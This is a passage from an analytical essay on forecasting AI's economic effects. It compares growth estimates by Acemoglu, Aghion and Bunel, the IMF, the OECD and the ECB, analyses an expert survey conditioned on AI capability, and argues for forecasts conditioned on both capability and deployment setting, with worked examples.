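The results of faster research would still have to reach people outside the laboratory. Narayanan and Kapoor think AI that improves itself would not overcome the external obstacles to its use, though they concede that they are more likely to be wrong if such self-improvement happens. The AI Futures Project replies that a superintelligent system could help its owners persuade officials to cut red tape. This is speculative, and the officials might have their own reasons to refuse. Chinese officials who profited from river transport had such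 reasons when builders proposed railways.

Some effects of a technology don't require many people to adopt it, though. American fracking raised the price of guar, which changed how people worked in Indian villages where nobody had drilled a well. A few laboratories using AI could similarly affect people who never use it, by discovering a new material or supplying an army. These effects depend much more on the setting of the laboratory or army than on that of the people affected.

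### Evidence that would separate the two views

More users, lower prices and higher test scores would not settle the dispute. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that models may keep improving quickly, and they say a new breakthrough should not make anyone more sceptical of their view. Their central claim is that a long chain of causes separates what AI can do from its effects on society, which they call "almost tautological". Their prediction that the economic effects will take decades is much easier to test.

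Researchers could repeat the Kenyan business trial with a current model. If struggling and successful owners now gained about equally, the newer model would be supplying some of the judgement that struggling owners lacked. If the gap stayed the same after several generations of models, forecasters could reasonably expect similar gaps elsewhere.

Company accounts could show whether AI is supplying its own complements. Customers who buy AI also spend money on consultants, training and staff to check the results. If this extra spending fell steeply for each dollar spent on AI, and quality did not fall, that would support those who expect the setting to matter less. Comparing similar tasks in licensed and unlicensed trades would help to separate the effects of law from those of unwritten knowledge, since licensing should slow AI adoption only in licensed trades, while unwritten knowledge should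 slow it in both.

The laboratories may provide the earliest test. If AI can do only the engineering, their research should speed up for a while and then level off as human judgement becomes the limit. If research keeps accelerating without a matching increase in staff or computing power, AI is probably taking over the judgement as well. Kapoor and colleagues plan to repeat their open-ended research trials with newer models, and the results should help show which is happening.

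## What current AI forecasts assume about deployment

Economists who forecast AI's effect on growth have to guess how quickly and how well people will use it, and that guess is often easy to miss. In 2023, Goldman Sachs estimated that generative AI could add about 1.5 percentage points a year to American labour productivity growth for ten years. *Forecasts of AI & Economic Growth* (Cunningham, 2025), a draft that summarises 14 forecasts, says those ten years begin only after businesses have widely adopted AI. With earlier technologies, productivity began to grow faster about 20 years after the breakthrough, when roughly half of businesses had adopted them. Reading the Goldman Sachs estimate as a forecast for 2023 to 2033 could therefore place the gains two decades too early.

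Martin Baily, Erik Brynjolfsson and Anton Korinek did a simpler calculation in the same year. If AI makes people who do cognitive work 30 per cent more productive, and such work makes up 60 per cent of the economy, output rises by 0.30 × 0.60 = 18 per cent. They allowed ten years for this, but the calculation does not account for workers who never use AI or don't benefit from it.

### The task-based formula

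Acemoglu (2025), in *The simple macroeconomics of AI*, a paper he first circulated in 2024, included such a term. He relied on Hulten's theorem, which implies that when a task becomes cheaper, the gain to the whole economy is roughly the task's share of all costs times the percentage saved on it. In simplified form, his estimate is

productivity gain = exposed × profitable × saving × labour share

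| Factor | Meaning | Acemoglu's value |
|---|---|---|
| Exposed | Share of work tasks that AI can do or speed up | 20% |
| Profitable | Share of those tasks that firms will find worth automating within ten years | 23% |
| Saving | Average cut in labour cost on the automated tasks | 27% |
| Labour share | Labour's share of total cost | About 57% |

Multiplying these gives

0.20 × 0.23 × 0.27 × 0.57 = 0.0071

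or 0.71 per cent more total factor productivity after ten years, which is about 0.07 percentage points a year. The first factor is mainly about capability and the third is a kind of yield. Most of the assumption about deployment is in the second.

Acemoglu then cut the total to less than 0.53 per cent, because the early experiments had tested tasks that are easy for AI to learn. He expects smaller savings where a good decision depends on many details of the situation, as it did for the Kenyan shopkeepers who wanted to raise their profits.

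Aghion and Bunel (2024), in *AI and Growth*, used the same formula with their own reading of the evidence. Their median estimate was 0.68 points a year, almost ten times Acemoglu's. Economists can end up that far apart without disagreeing wildly about any one factor, because the factors multiply. Suppose, with invented figures, that 60 per cent of tasks are exposed, that firms profitably automate 60 per cent of those, and that they save 35 per cent on each. The gain is then

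0.60 × 0.60 × 0.35 × 0.57 = 0.072

or about 0.7 points a year. Compared with Acemoglu's values, exposure is three times as high, the profitable share is 2.6 times as high and the saving is less than a third higher.

Aghion and Bunel also estimated AI's effect from past technologies. AI would add 0.8 percentage points a year to productivity growth if it matched digital technology in the United States in the late 1990s and early 2000s, and 1.3 if it matched electricity in Europe in the 1920s. This method assumes that AI will be deployed under the same conditions as the earlier technology, including similar infrastructure and management. The electricity comparison is also doubtful because Ristuccia and Solomou found no general gain from electrification in European factories.

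Both papers are now mainly of historical interest. Acemoglu drew on experiments with AI models from 2022 and 2023. *AI Economics* (2026), a page on a personal website, compares his result with estimates of 0.7 to 1.8 percentage points a year, based on records of how people used Claude in late 2025. Better models may explain part of the difference. But Anthropic estimated the time savings by asking Claude how long each task would take with and without AI, and people tend not to bring an AI the tasks it does badly.

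Forecasters still use Acemoglu's figure of 23 per cent for the share of tasks worth automating, although it comes from a study of computer vision (software that interprets images). According to Cunningham's summaries, economists at the International Monetary Fund (IMF) used it for Europe in 2025, and the Penn Wharton Budget Model, a forecasting group at the University of Pennsylvania, used it for the United States. The share is probably higher by now, because a firm can use AI to draft letters without building its own vision system, and the price of a given level of AI performance has fallen very fast. But firms also pay for checking and reorganising, and nobody has measured the share well.

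The Penn Wharton forecast assumes that AI will spread on a schedule based on earlier technologies, with 40 to 50 per cent of workers using it by the end of the first decade. It puts the gain at 1.5 per cent by 2035, or 0.15 percentage points a year. By Gallup's figures for the end of 2025, American adoption is well ahead of that schedule if occasional use counts, but well short of its end point if it doesn't.

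The formula also leaves out new products and new ways of organising work. An economist in 1900 who applied it to electric motors might have multiplied fuel's share of factory costs, at most 3 per cent, by the 25 per cent of fuel that motors saved, and forecast a gain of 0.75 per cent, but the large gains came from rearranging the factory. The IMF economists accepted that the formula misses such changes, so they forecast only five years ahead.

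### Estimates for different countries

Several newer forecasts compare countries. The table includes Cunningham's summaries of estimates from the European Central Bank (ECB), the IMF and the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries. It also includes an estimate by the economist Jonathan Haskel, from the abstract of a 2026 talk posted by MS2Discovery, a Canadian research institute.

| Forecast | Place | Extra growth, percentage points a year |
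|---|---|---|
| OECD, June 2025 | United States and Britain | 0.4 to 1.3 |
| OECD, June 2025 | Several other G7 countries | Up to half less |
| ECB, March 2025 | Euro area | About 0.3 |
| IMF, April 2025 | Europe | About 0.2 |
| IMF, April 2025 | Luxembourg | About 0.4 |
| IMF, April 2025 | Romania | Under 0.1 |
| Haskel, 2026 | United States | Up to 1 |
| Haskel, 2026 | Europe | About 0.3 |

(The OECD and Haskel figures are for labour productivity and the ECB's is for total factor productivity, so they are not strictly comparable.)

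OECD economists have also raised their main estimate. In 2024 they expected AI to add 0.25 to 0.6 percentage points a year to American total factor productivity growth. By December 2025 their range was 0.3 to 0.9, according to the economics blogger himaginary (2025), in *奇跡か伝説か*.

The IMF and OECD economists explain the differences between countries mainly by the jobs people do. Luxembourg has many bankers, whose work is highly exposed to AI, and Romania has fewer. The OECD economists also assume that some countries will adopt AI faster. Cunningham's summaries mention no difference in how much a firm saves once it uses AI on a given task. This was often the biggest difference with earlier technologies, such as computers in American-owned and British-owned businesses.

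The ECB economists came closer to allowing for such differences. They began with a gain of 3.5 per cent over ten years, then adjusted it using indices of countries' readiness for AI and general productive capacity. This reduced the gain by about a sixth, to 2.9 per cent. That may be reasonable within the euro area, where countries are fairly similar, but it would be a very small allowance for a comparison between countries such as Belgium and Kenya.

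Some forecasts treat limits on using AI as though they were limits on what AI can do. The IMF economists estimated that regulation could cut Europe's gains by more than 30 per cent. To get this figure, they halved exposure in the tasks and industries that the rules affect. The estimate is usable, but a reader who saw only the lower exposure might conclude that European workers had jobs AI couldn't help with.

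Benjamin Verschuere and Angus Cameron complain that economists focus on AI's current capabilities and neglect how fast it spreads and how much of each job it could eventually affect. ProMarket reports that Verschuere and Cameron's own model predicts about $2 trillion of extra output in the long run and the loss of about 20 million American jobs.

### A survey that fixed capability

For *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) asked individual respondents what they would expect at several levels of AI capability, a comparison missing from the forecasts above. Between October 2025 and February 2026, they surveyed 69 economists, 27 people working at AI companies, 25 AI policy researchers, 401 members of the American public and 38 "superforecasters", people with a record of unusually accurate predictions. Respondents took eight hours on average.

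Only a small minority of the 4,866 experts the group invited took part. The economists who took part were younger and more often European than those invited, and only two came from the list of well-known economists. Karger and colleagues weighted the economists' answers by experience and location to correct for some of this.

Each respondent gave probabilities for three scenarios and forecast the American economy in each. The table lists some of what AI can do in each scenario by the end of 2030, followed by the economists' answers.

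| | Slow | Moderate | Rapid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research | Reviews literature as well as a capable PhD student | Helps laboratories improve solar cells quickly | Cuts years of research to months or days |
| Freelance programming | Does half of the jobs that take a person a day | Does almost all jobs of up to five days | Does at least as well as any human freelancer |
| Household robots | Load dishwashers slowly in some homes | Load them as fast as most people in any American home | Do this and fix the plumbing in any home in the world |
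| Average probability | 38.6% | 47.4% | 14.0% |
| Median growth forecast, 2025–29 | 2.0% a year | 2.6% | 3.3% |
| Median growth forecast, 2045–49 | 2.0% a year | 2.8% | 3.5% |

Karger and colleagues gave respondents scenarios that specified what AI could do but not how widely people would use it. AI counted as able to do a task only if it could do it as reliably as a human professional and for no more than that person's pay. The researchers reminded respondents that regulation, social norms or slow integration could keep people from using AI for everything it can do.

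When economists took all the scenarios into account, their median forecast was that the American economy would grow by 2.5 per cent a year in both 2025–29 and 2045–49. Eight of the nine government and private forecasts that Karger and colleagues collected for 2025–29 were lower, at about 2 per cent. If AI progressed rapidly, the economists expected annual growth of 3.3 per cent in the first period and 3.5 per cent in the second. That would make the economy about 25 per cent larger in 2050 than they otherwise expected, but average annual growth between 1951 and 1973 was higher than either rate.

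The company and policy experts expected more growth from rapid progress, with medians of 3.7 per cent in the first period and 5.3 per cent in the second. Superforecasters expected 3.7 and 4.0 per cent.

Economists also forecast the share of American working hours in which people would use generative AI, which is close to a direct measure of deployment. That share was about 3 per cent in 2024. The median economist expected it to reach 8 per cent in 2030 with slow progress, 13 per cent with moderate progress and only 24 per cent with rapid progress, even though AI in the rapid scenario could outdo people at most tasks.

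Economists most often gave slow, uneven adoption as the reason for modest growth, according to *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, the Forecasting Research Institute's summary of the survey. They pointed to the decades of delay with electricity, cars and personal computers. They also mentioned an ageing population, trade wars, and shortages of chips and power. Karger and colleagues suggest that respondents may also have stayed too close to past growth rates, which the survey displayed prominently.

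### Splitting up the uncertainty about growth

Karger and colleagues also estimated how much of the uncertainty about growth in 2025–29 comes from not knowing how capable AI will be. They used a rule of probability called the law of total variance:

Var(Y) = E[Var(Y|S)] + Var(E[Y|S])

Y is the growth rate, S is the scenario, E is the average, and Var is the variance, a measure of spread equal to the square of the standard deviation. The first term measures how much growth could vary within a scenario, averaged over the scenarios. The second measures how much expected growth differs between scenarios.

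The economists' forecasts had a standard deviation of 1.98 percentage points in the rapid scenario and 1.36 in the other two combined. With a 14 per cent chance of rapid progress, the first term is roughly

0.14 × 1.98² + 0.86 × 1.36² = 2.14

The overall standard deviation was 1.49, so the total variance is about 2.22. About 96 per cent of that variance is within scenarios. The published figure, which excludes economists who gave inconsistent answers, is 94.9 per cent.

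Each term then splits again, into what individual economists were unsure about and what they disagreed with each other about.

| Source of variation in growth forecasts | Share |
|---|---|
| Each economist's own uncertainty about growth within a scenario | 78.7% |
| Disagreement between economists about growth within a scenario | 16.1% |
| Each economist's own uncertainty about which scenario will happen | 4.9% |
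| Disagreement between economists about which scenario will happen | 0.3% |

The two kinds of disagreement together account for 16.4 per cent, and nearly all of that is disagreement about growth at a given level of AI capability. Karger and colleagues conclude that economists disagree mainly about AI's economic effects rather than its progress. The company and policy experts showed the same pattern. Disagreement within scenarios accounted for 14.3 per cent, and disagreement about which scenario will happen accounted for 0.5 per cent.

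The 94.9 per cent includes the effects of recessions, wars, immigration, tax policy and everything else that can change American growth over five years, so it does not measure the effect of deployment alone. About 73 per cent of the total variance arises within the slow and moderate scenarios, and much of it would presumably exist without generative AI. The 16.1 per cent has the same problem, since economists who agree completely about AI can still disagree about immigration.

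The small share for capability also depends on how little economists expect capability to change growth. With two scenarios, the second term equals

p × (1 − p) × d²

where p is the probability of rapid progress and d is the growth it adds. If p is 0.14 and d is 1 percentage point, the term is 0.12, or about 5 per cent of the total variance. If economists thought that rapid progress would add 5 points, it would be 3.0, which is more than all the variation within scenarios. Karger and colleagues give an invented example in which two forecasters expect growth of 6 or 8 per cent with rapid progress and little more than 2 per cent without it. In that case, 89 per cent of the variance comes from the difference between scenarios.

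The calculation slightly understates the role of capability because it combines the slow and moderate scenarios. It combines them because economists gave a full range of forecasts only for rapid progress and for all scenarios together. The medians for slow and moderate progress differ by 0.6 points, which implies that separating the two scenarios would attribute roughly another 3 per cent of the variance to capability. Respondents may also have interpreted the same scenario differently. Those who departed from the descriptions mostly imagined more capable software and clumsier robots than described.

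### Cunningham's opposing view

The economist Tom Cunningham had reached the opposite conclusion in 2025. "The disagreement is about the AI, not about the economics", he wrote in a passage that Karger and colleagues quote. In his view, economists disagree mainly about how fast capabilities will improve, and less about AI's current effects, how quickly it will spread or how well it can replace human services.

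The forecasts Cunningham collected broadly rise with how capable the forecaster assumed AI would be. Acemoglu, whose forecast was among the lowest, assumed AI roughly like that of 2023. The highest forecasts came from models in which AI takes over most or all human work, such as one by Epoch AI that predicts growth of 30 per cent a year. It isn't surprising that capability mattered more in Cunningham's comparison than in Karger and colleagues', since his forecasters imagined very different technologies, while theirs were all given the same three descriptions.

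The surveyed economists may never have really imagined the rapid scenario. In *Taking AGI Literally*, Cunningham (2026) admits that in two years of work on the economics of AI he had not properly asked himself what would happen if computers could do everything people can. He now thinks this might happen and that the effects would be enormous. If the surveyed economists haven't properly considered the question either, their forecast of 3.5 per cent may reflect that omission more than a judgement about deployment. Respondents spent hours on the survey and explained their reasoning, but they could still have overlooked the question.

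Some economists have considered rapid AI progress and still expect modest growth for a while. Charles Jones thinks AI will probably be the most transformative technology of the modern era but will add only modestly to growth in the medium term, according to Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026).

A second survey, which put the same scenarios to a separate expert panel in February 2026, also counts against Cunningham. Its median economist gave rapid progress a 20 per cent chance, double the main survey's figure, but forecast the same overall growth of 2.5 per cent for 2025–29. Beliefs about capability had apparently changed, or differed between the two groups, without much effect on the economic forecast.

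Disagreements about the pace of AI progress are also hard to separate from disagreements about how much barriers to adoption matter. The Carnegie Endowment (2026), an American think tank, treated the two as a single dispute in its review of the debate about AI and jobs.

### One country, and faster AI progress since February 2026

The survey's economic questions were all about the United States, although only 35 per cent of the economists were based in North America. The answers therefore don't show whether rapid AI progress would raise growth more in the United States than in Italy or India. If it would, the gap between those countries could be large even if they all had equally capable AI.

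AI has also become more capable since the survey closed. By October, OpenAI's agents were completing twice the share of short research tasks that they had in March. In October 2026 OpenAI's models also proved the local smoothing conjecture, a problem about waves that had been open since 1991, as the company reported in *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding*. The slow scenario, in which AI in 2030 rarely finds new solutions to difficult problems, therefore already looks too pessimistic about mathematics, though the scenarios also cover robots and much else.

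Brynjolfsson thinks economists' understanding of AI's effects has not kept up. Fortune (2026) reports that in July he helped organise a public statement calling for action to steer AI towards complementing workers. Acemoglu signed it, although Brynjolfsson had earlier said he was puzzled by many of Acemoglu's projections.

News about capability alone would not change the surveyed economists' growth forecasts much. Weighting their median forecasts for 2025–29 by their average probabilities gives

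0.386 × 2.0 + 0.474 × 2.6 + 0.140 × 3.3 = 2.5 per cent

If the forecasters now gave slow progress a 10 per cent chance, moderate progress 50 per cent and rapid progress 40 per cent, the same calculation would give growth of 2.8 per cent. To forecast much faster growth, they would have to change their minds about how a given level of AI capability would affect the economy.

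## Whether to condition AI forecasts on capability, setting or both

Karger and colleagues told their respondents what AI could do in 2030 and left them to guess how people would use it. A forecaster could instead specify how people will use AI and guess how capable it will be, or specify both. All three are conditional forecasts, which predict an outcome assuming a stated condition holds. Karger and colleagues note that economic predictions about AI are always "joint forecasts" of its capabilities and its spread. A forecaster who mentions only one is still assuming something about the other.

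### The case for the setting

The earlier cases support conditioning forecasts on the setting, meaning the users, organisations, laws, infrastructure and markets around a technology. English and Indian mills got very different output per worker from similar machines, and the same AI adviser helped some Kenyan business owners and harmed others. Knowing in 1910 exactly how much looms would improve would not have been enough to predict that Japanese mills would pull so far ahead of Indian ones.

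Murugan, Aguirre and colleagues (2026), in *The Jagged Global Economy*, provide a similar comparison for AI. They took a score for how much of each occupation's work current AI could speed up, then averaged the scores over the jobs people do in each of 141 countries:

national exposure = sum of (occupation's share of workers × occupation's score)

The results ranged from 0.14 in Burundi, where most people farm, to 0.37 in Luxembourg. Exposure alone accounted for 77 per cent of the differences between countries in Claude use, 81 per cent in ChatGPT use and 61 per cent in Microsoft's broader measure. But once the researchers allowed for national income and the share of workers in white-collar jobs, exposure explained almost nothing more, so also knowing which tasks AI does best would barely improve a prediction of a country's AI use.

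This evidence is weaker than it seems, because the white-collar share explains 91 per cent of the variation in exposure, so exposure can explain little beyond what that share does. The evidence also concerns use of the technology rather than the gains from it.

Developing the best models doesn't guarantee that a country will use AI widely either. Microsoft reports that the United States led in AI models and infrastructure in late 2025 but slipped from 23rd to 24th in the share of people using AI. It had risen only to 21st in Microsoft's figures for the first quarter of 2026.

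Comparisons between places tend to exaggerate the importance of the setting, because people in most countries can use much the same models at any one time. Differences in capability therefore can't explain much of the difference in results.

### The case for capability

Following the same people over time has the opposite bias, because models improve quickly while most settings change slowly. AI slowed down the programmers METR studied in early 2025 but probably sped them up in the later experiment with newer tools. Capability also limits what any setting can achieve. A firm could not have handed its customer calls to a chatbot from 2019, however much training or reorganisation it did.

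Forecasters can also check predictions about capability sooner, since developers and outside testers publish results for almost every new model. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a review for the research organisation RAND that AI models largely drafted, describes an experiment that ran from 2021 to 2023. AI experts and superforecasters both badly underestimated how well models would do on tests such as MATH, a set of competition mathematics problems. By the second year the machine-learning researchers had improved their forecasts, but the superforecasters' forecasts were still too low. Forecasts of deployment have no comparable record. Sarma and colleagues say the field lacks models with validated parameters for predicting AI's effects on society from its capabilities.

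Measures of capability have their own faults. Leading tests often stop being useful within two years because the best models score near the maximum. Forecasts also depend on how the capability is worded. In a 2023 survey, AI researchers' median date for machines matching or exceeding human performance was 2047, but their median date for the "full automation of labor" was 2116.

Capability may also matter more for AI than it did for looms or motors, because better models might supply some of what their users lack and so improve the setting.

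### A worked example

Suppose AI adds the following amounts to a country's annual growth, in percentage points, and all four combinations are equally likely. The figures are invented.

| | Poor setting | Good setting |
|---|---|---|
| Low capability | 0.2 | 0.5 |
| High capability | 0.5 | 2.5 |

The average is 0.925 points. A forecaster who learns only that capability will be high should raise the forecast to 1.5, halfway between the two possible outcomes of 0.5 and 2.5. That forecast will be wrong by one point either way. A forecaster who learns only that the setting will be good has the same problem.

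The total variance is

[(0.2 − 0.925)² + 2 × (0.5 − 0.925)² + (2.5 − 0.925)²] / 4 = 0.842

Growth averages 0.35 points with low capability and 1.5 with high, each 0.575 from the overall average. Capability alone therefore explains a variance of 0.575² = 0.331, or about 39 per cent of the total. The same calculation gives another 39 per cent for the setting alone, so neither condition can substitute for the other. The remaining 21 per cent is the interaction, the additional effect of having both.

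A good setting adds only 0.3 points when AI is weak but 2.0 points when it is strong, so forecasters need to know more about the setting as AI improves. The next table keeps the same growth figures but changes how likely each combination of capability and setting is.

| Assumption | Explained by capability alone | Explained by setting alone |
|---|---|---|
| All four combinations equally likely | 39% | 39% |
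| High capability 90% likely, good setting 50% likely | 12% | 82% |
| Setting matches capability 80% of the time | 72% | 72% |

The second row describes someone who is already fairly sure that AI will be very capable, and whose remaining uncertainty is mostly about the setting. In the third row, the setting tends to be good when capability is high, as it would if AI improved its own setting. Knowing capability then helps a great deal, but so does knowing the setting, because each is a good clue to the other. (The two shares in that row overlap, so they add up to more than 100 per cent.)

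All this depends on strong AI adding 2.5 points in a good setting. If it added only 0.8, the effects of capability and setting would simply add up, with no interaction. Evidence on village electricity and on computers suggests that technologies and settings often reinforce each other, but nobody has measured how strongly they do so for AI.

### How many people have to use AI

The setting matters much more for some outcomes than for others.

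| Outcome | Who has to use AI | What a forecast most needs to specify |
|---|---|---|
| Higher national productivity | Millions of workers | Capability, hours of use, how firms reorganise |
| Fewer jobs in one occupation | Many of its employers | Capability, cost, law, demand for the work |
| A new medicine in general use | One laboratory to discover it | Capability, then trials, approval and manufacturing |
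| A mathematical proof | One laboratory | Capability |
| A severe act of misuse | One person or group | Capability, who has access, victims' defences |

On 5 December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced that their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet while testing unreleased models. The models therefore had effects before the public could use them. Both companies plan to move their systems to newer cryptographic standards in the first half of 2027 instead of several years later, and they support the US government's call for others to speed up too. They say the weaknesses are not an immediate threat to the public and do not affect the newer standards.

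This could matter without AI spreading because the cryptography was already in wide use. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) had described two other findings in July. One significantly weakened HAWK, a digital signature scheme designed to resist quantum computers. The other was a new attack on a simplified version of AES, a very widely used cipher. Neither affected any system in use, so they required much less action.

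What happens next depends more on the setting. Every bank and hospital that relies on the affected cryptography has to find and replace it, and badly run ones will probably take longest. Forecasting how many hospitals will be safe by 2030 therefore requires detailed assumptions about hospitals, whereas forecasting when AI would find such weaknesses required few assumptions beyond capability.

Misuse differs from productivity because it depends on the most dangerous user rather than the average one. Suppose, with invented figures, that each person with access to a dangerous model has a 1 in 10 million chance of causing a disaster with it in a given year. If 100,000 people have access, the chance of at least one disaster that year is about 1 per cent. If 10 million have access, it is

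1 − (1 − 1/10,000,000)^10,000,000 = 0.63, or 63 per cent

A single user is enough to cause the outcome being forecast, but forecasters still have to specify how many people can get the model. The time a typical user spends on it hardly matters.

Sarma and colleagues therefore recommend that governments base security measures mainly on what models can demonstrably do, because a model that could help design a dangerous pathogen is a concern as soon as it exists. Policies on jobs can respond to observed effects such as layoffs. But retraining schemes and better unemployment insurance take years to set up, so a government that starts only after the layoffs will be too late.

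### National readiness indices

Several organisations already try to measure the setting by scoring countries on how ready they are for AI. The IMF's AI Preparedness Index covers digital infrastructure, skills and labour policy, innovation and economic integration, and regulation and ethics. *Who Can Change Course?* (2026) lists 2023 scores of 0.77 for the United States, 0.70 for France and 0.64 for China, out of a possible 1.

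These indices often disagree. *Are we ready for AI?* (Levy Yeyati, 2025) compared seven of them and found an average correlation of only 0.33. Estonia came 5th in the IMF's ranking but 32nd in one by Tortoise Media, which gives more weight to start-ups and commercial success. The indices partly measure different things, but even their scores for innovation and research had an average correlation of only 0.58. The IMF's index and one by the consultancy Oxford Insights agree closely, with a correlation of 0.93. That could mean that both measure something real, or that both miss the same things.

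Governments can also improve a score without improving much else. Levy Yeyati reports anecdotal evidence that several Latin American countries published AI strategies, often in English, to become more visible in the indices, even when they had almost no budget to carry them out. The World Bank's *AI readiness is a policy choice* is more optimistic about what policy can do. It points to Rwanda, which is very poor but has privacy laws in line with international standards and an office for responsible AI, and scores higher than some much richer countries. The laws and the office may well be useful, but they do not show that Rwandan firms get more out of AI.

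There is little evidence that the indices predict anything that income would not. The United States is at or near the top of nearly all of them, yet 23 countries had a higher share of people using AI in late 2025. The indices would probably do better in a comparison of many countries, because richer countries tend to score higher on most of them and also use AI more. In *AI Diffusion Technical Report*, Misra, Wang and colleagues (2025) found a strong correlation between AI use and national income across 147 economies. To test the indices fairly, researchers would therefore need to check whether a country's 2023 score predicted its later gains from AI better than its income did. They can't yet do this properly because there are no comparable figures for gains across many countries.

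A national score also leaves out effects that come from abroad. Murugan and colleagues report that money sent home by migrants equalled 47.9 per cent of Tajikistan's national income in 2024, and that most of it probably came from Russia. If AI reduced migrants' earnings in Russia, Tajik families could lose income even if nobody in Tajikistan used AI.

Measures narrower than a country's "readiness" may be more useful to forecasters. The Milken Institute, an American think tank, found that transparency and public governance were most strongly associated with deeper AI adoption by firms, and that access to finance was also important. In most countries, more than a third of firms said upfront costs were a key barrier. The price of credit is easier for a forecaster to look up than readiness.

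### Rewriting a vague forecast

Karger and colleagues quote Jamie Dimon, the head of the bank JPMorgan Chase, who said that AI "will eliminate jobs", and Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, who predicted that "whole classes of jobs" will disappear. Dimon's quoted forecast doesn't include a number, so it would be correct even if AI eliminated only a few jobs. Altman's is bolder, but he doesn't name an occupation, a country or a date in the quoted words.

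Here is one way to turn Altman's prediction into a checkable forecast, using customer support in one country. The thresholds are only illustrations.

| Part of the forecast | What it specifies |
|---|---|
| Capability, end of 2028 | An AI service on general sale resolves 90% of a random sample of support calls as well as a trained worker, in the country's main language and at lower cost |
| Hours of use, end of 2028 | Support workers use AI in at least half of their working hours |
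| Processes redesigned, end of 2028 | At least half of large employers send calls to AI first |
| Legal permission, end of 2028 | No law requires a person to answer |
| Power supply, end of 2028 | Call centres lose power for less than 1% of working hours |
| Outcome, end of 2031 | The country has at least 30% fewer support workers than at the end of 2026 |

The forecaster then gives a probability for each branch, counting the setting as good only if all four of its conditions hold. These probabilities are also invented.

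| | Chance of this branch | Chance of the outcome in this branch |
|---|---|---|
| Capability and good setting | 35% | 50% |
| Capability only | 35% | 15% |
| Good setting only | 3% | 20% |
| Neither | 27% | 5% |

The overall chance is

(0.35 × 0.50) + (0.35 × 0.15) + (0.03 × 0.20) + (0.27 × 0.05) = 0.247, or about 25 per cent

A reader who thinks 25 per cent is too low can now say whether they expect AI to improve faster, employers to reorganise sooner, or reorganisation to eliminate more jobs than the forecaster does. The conditions also come three years before the outcome, and none of them concerns the number of workers. If one condition were that employers had already replaced a third of their staff, the forecast would be almost certain to come true.

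*Cognitive Commons in the Age of Generative Intelligence* (2026) recommends stating such conditional branches alongside single-number forecasts, because a conditional forecast "cannot be honestly reduced to a slogan". People may still leave out the condition, as they easily can with Goldman Sachs's growth estimate.

Even an accurate conditional forecast does not show what would happen if a government brought about its conditions. For example, the employers that send calls to AI first may be those that already planned to cut staff. Sarma and colleagues want forecasters to ask how outcomes would change under different policies, which is more useful but requires them to be right about causes. Experiments can test such forecasts. *Can Artificial Intelligence Forecast Treatment Effects in Economics?* (2026) compared AI models' forecasts with the effects reported in economics papers and found that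 larger forecasts generally went with larger reported effects. Forecasters could similarly predict an AI tool's effect in well-run and badly run clinics before a trial, and the results would show whether they had understood the difference.

### Objections

Some parts of a setting are very hard to measure. Bloom and colleagues needed a large team of interviewers to score firms' management, whereas laws and power cuts are much easier to check. Even estimates of how many firms use AI vary widely between surveys, so forecasters also have to specify which data will settle a forecast.

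A second objection is that the setting will change as AI improves. If better AI attracts more users, a forecast that holds use constant leaves out part of AI's effect. In the customer-support example, a good setting is therefore much more likely with capable AI (50 per cent) than without it (10 per cent). Holding the setting constant makes sense for a narrower question, such as how much next year's models would help firms that still have frequent power cuts.

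Too many conditions can make a forecast impossible to test. Ten yes-or-no conditions produce 2^10 = 1,024 branches, and any one country will end up in only one of them. Forecasters should keep to the few conditions that would change their answer most. They can also make the same forecast for many places at once. This works better when the forecast is conditioned on setting, because settings will vary across countries and firms in 2030. AI will have reached only one level of capability by then, so at least two of the three sets of scenario forecasts in Karger and colleagues' survey can never be tested.

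The most serious objection is that a forecaster can use context to excuse any mistake, as supporters of the theory of general-purpose technologies could with Germany's factories. Stating the conditions in advance limits such excuses, and scoring forecasts penalizes them. The Brier score is the average squared difference between the forecast probability and the result (1 if the event happened, 0 if it did not), so lower scores are better.

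Suppose five of ten countries meet the conditions for a large fall in support jobs. One forecaster ignores the conditions and gives every country a 30 per cent chance of such a fall. Another gives the five that meet them a 60 per cent chance and the rest 5 per cent. Support jobs then fall sharply in three countries.

| Where jobs fell | Score ignoring the setting | Score using the setting |
|---|---|---|
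| Three countries that met the conditions | 0.21 | 0.12 |
| One that met them and two that did not | 0.21 | 0.34 |

A forecaster who uses the setting but chooses the wrong conditions scores worse than if they had ignored the setting, and explaining the mistake later doesn't change the score.
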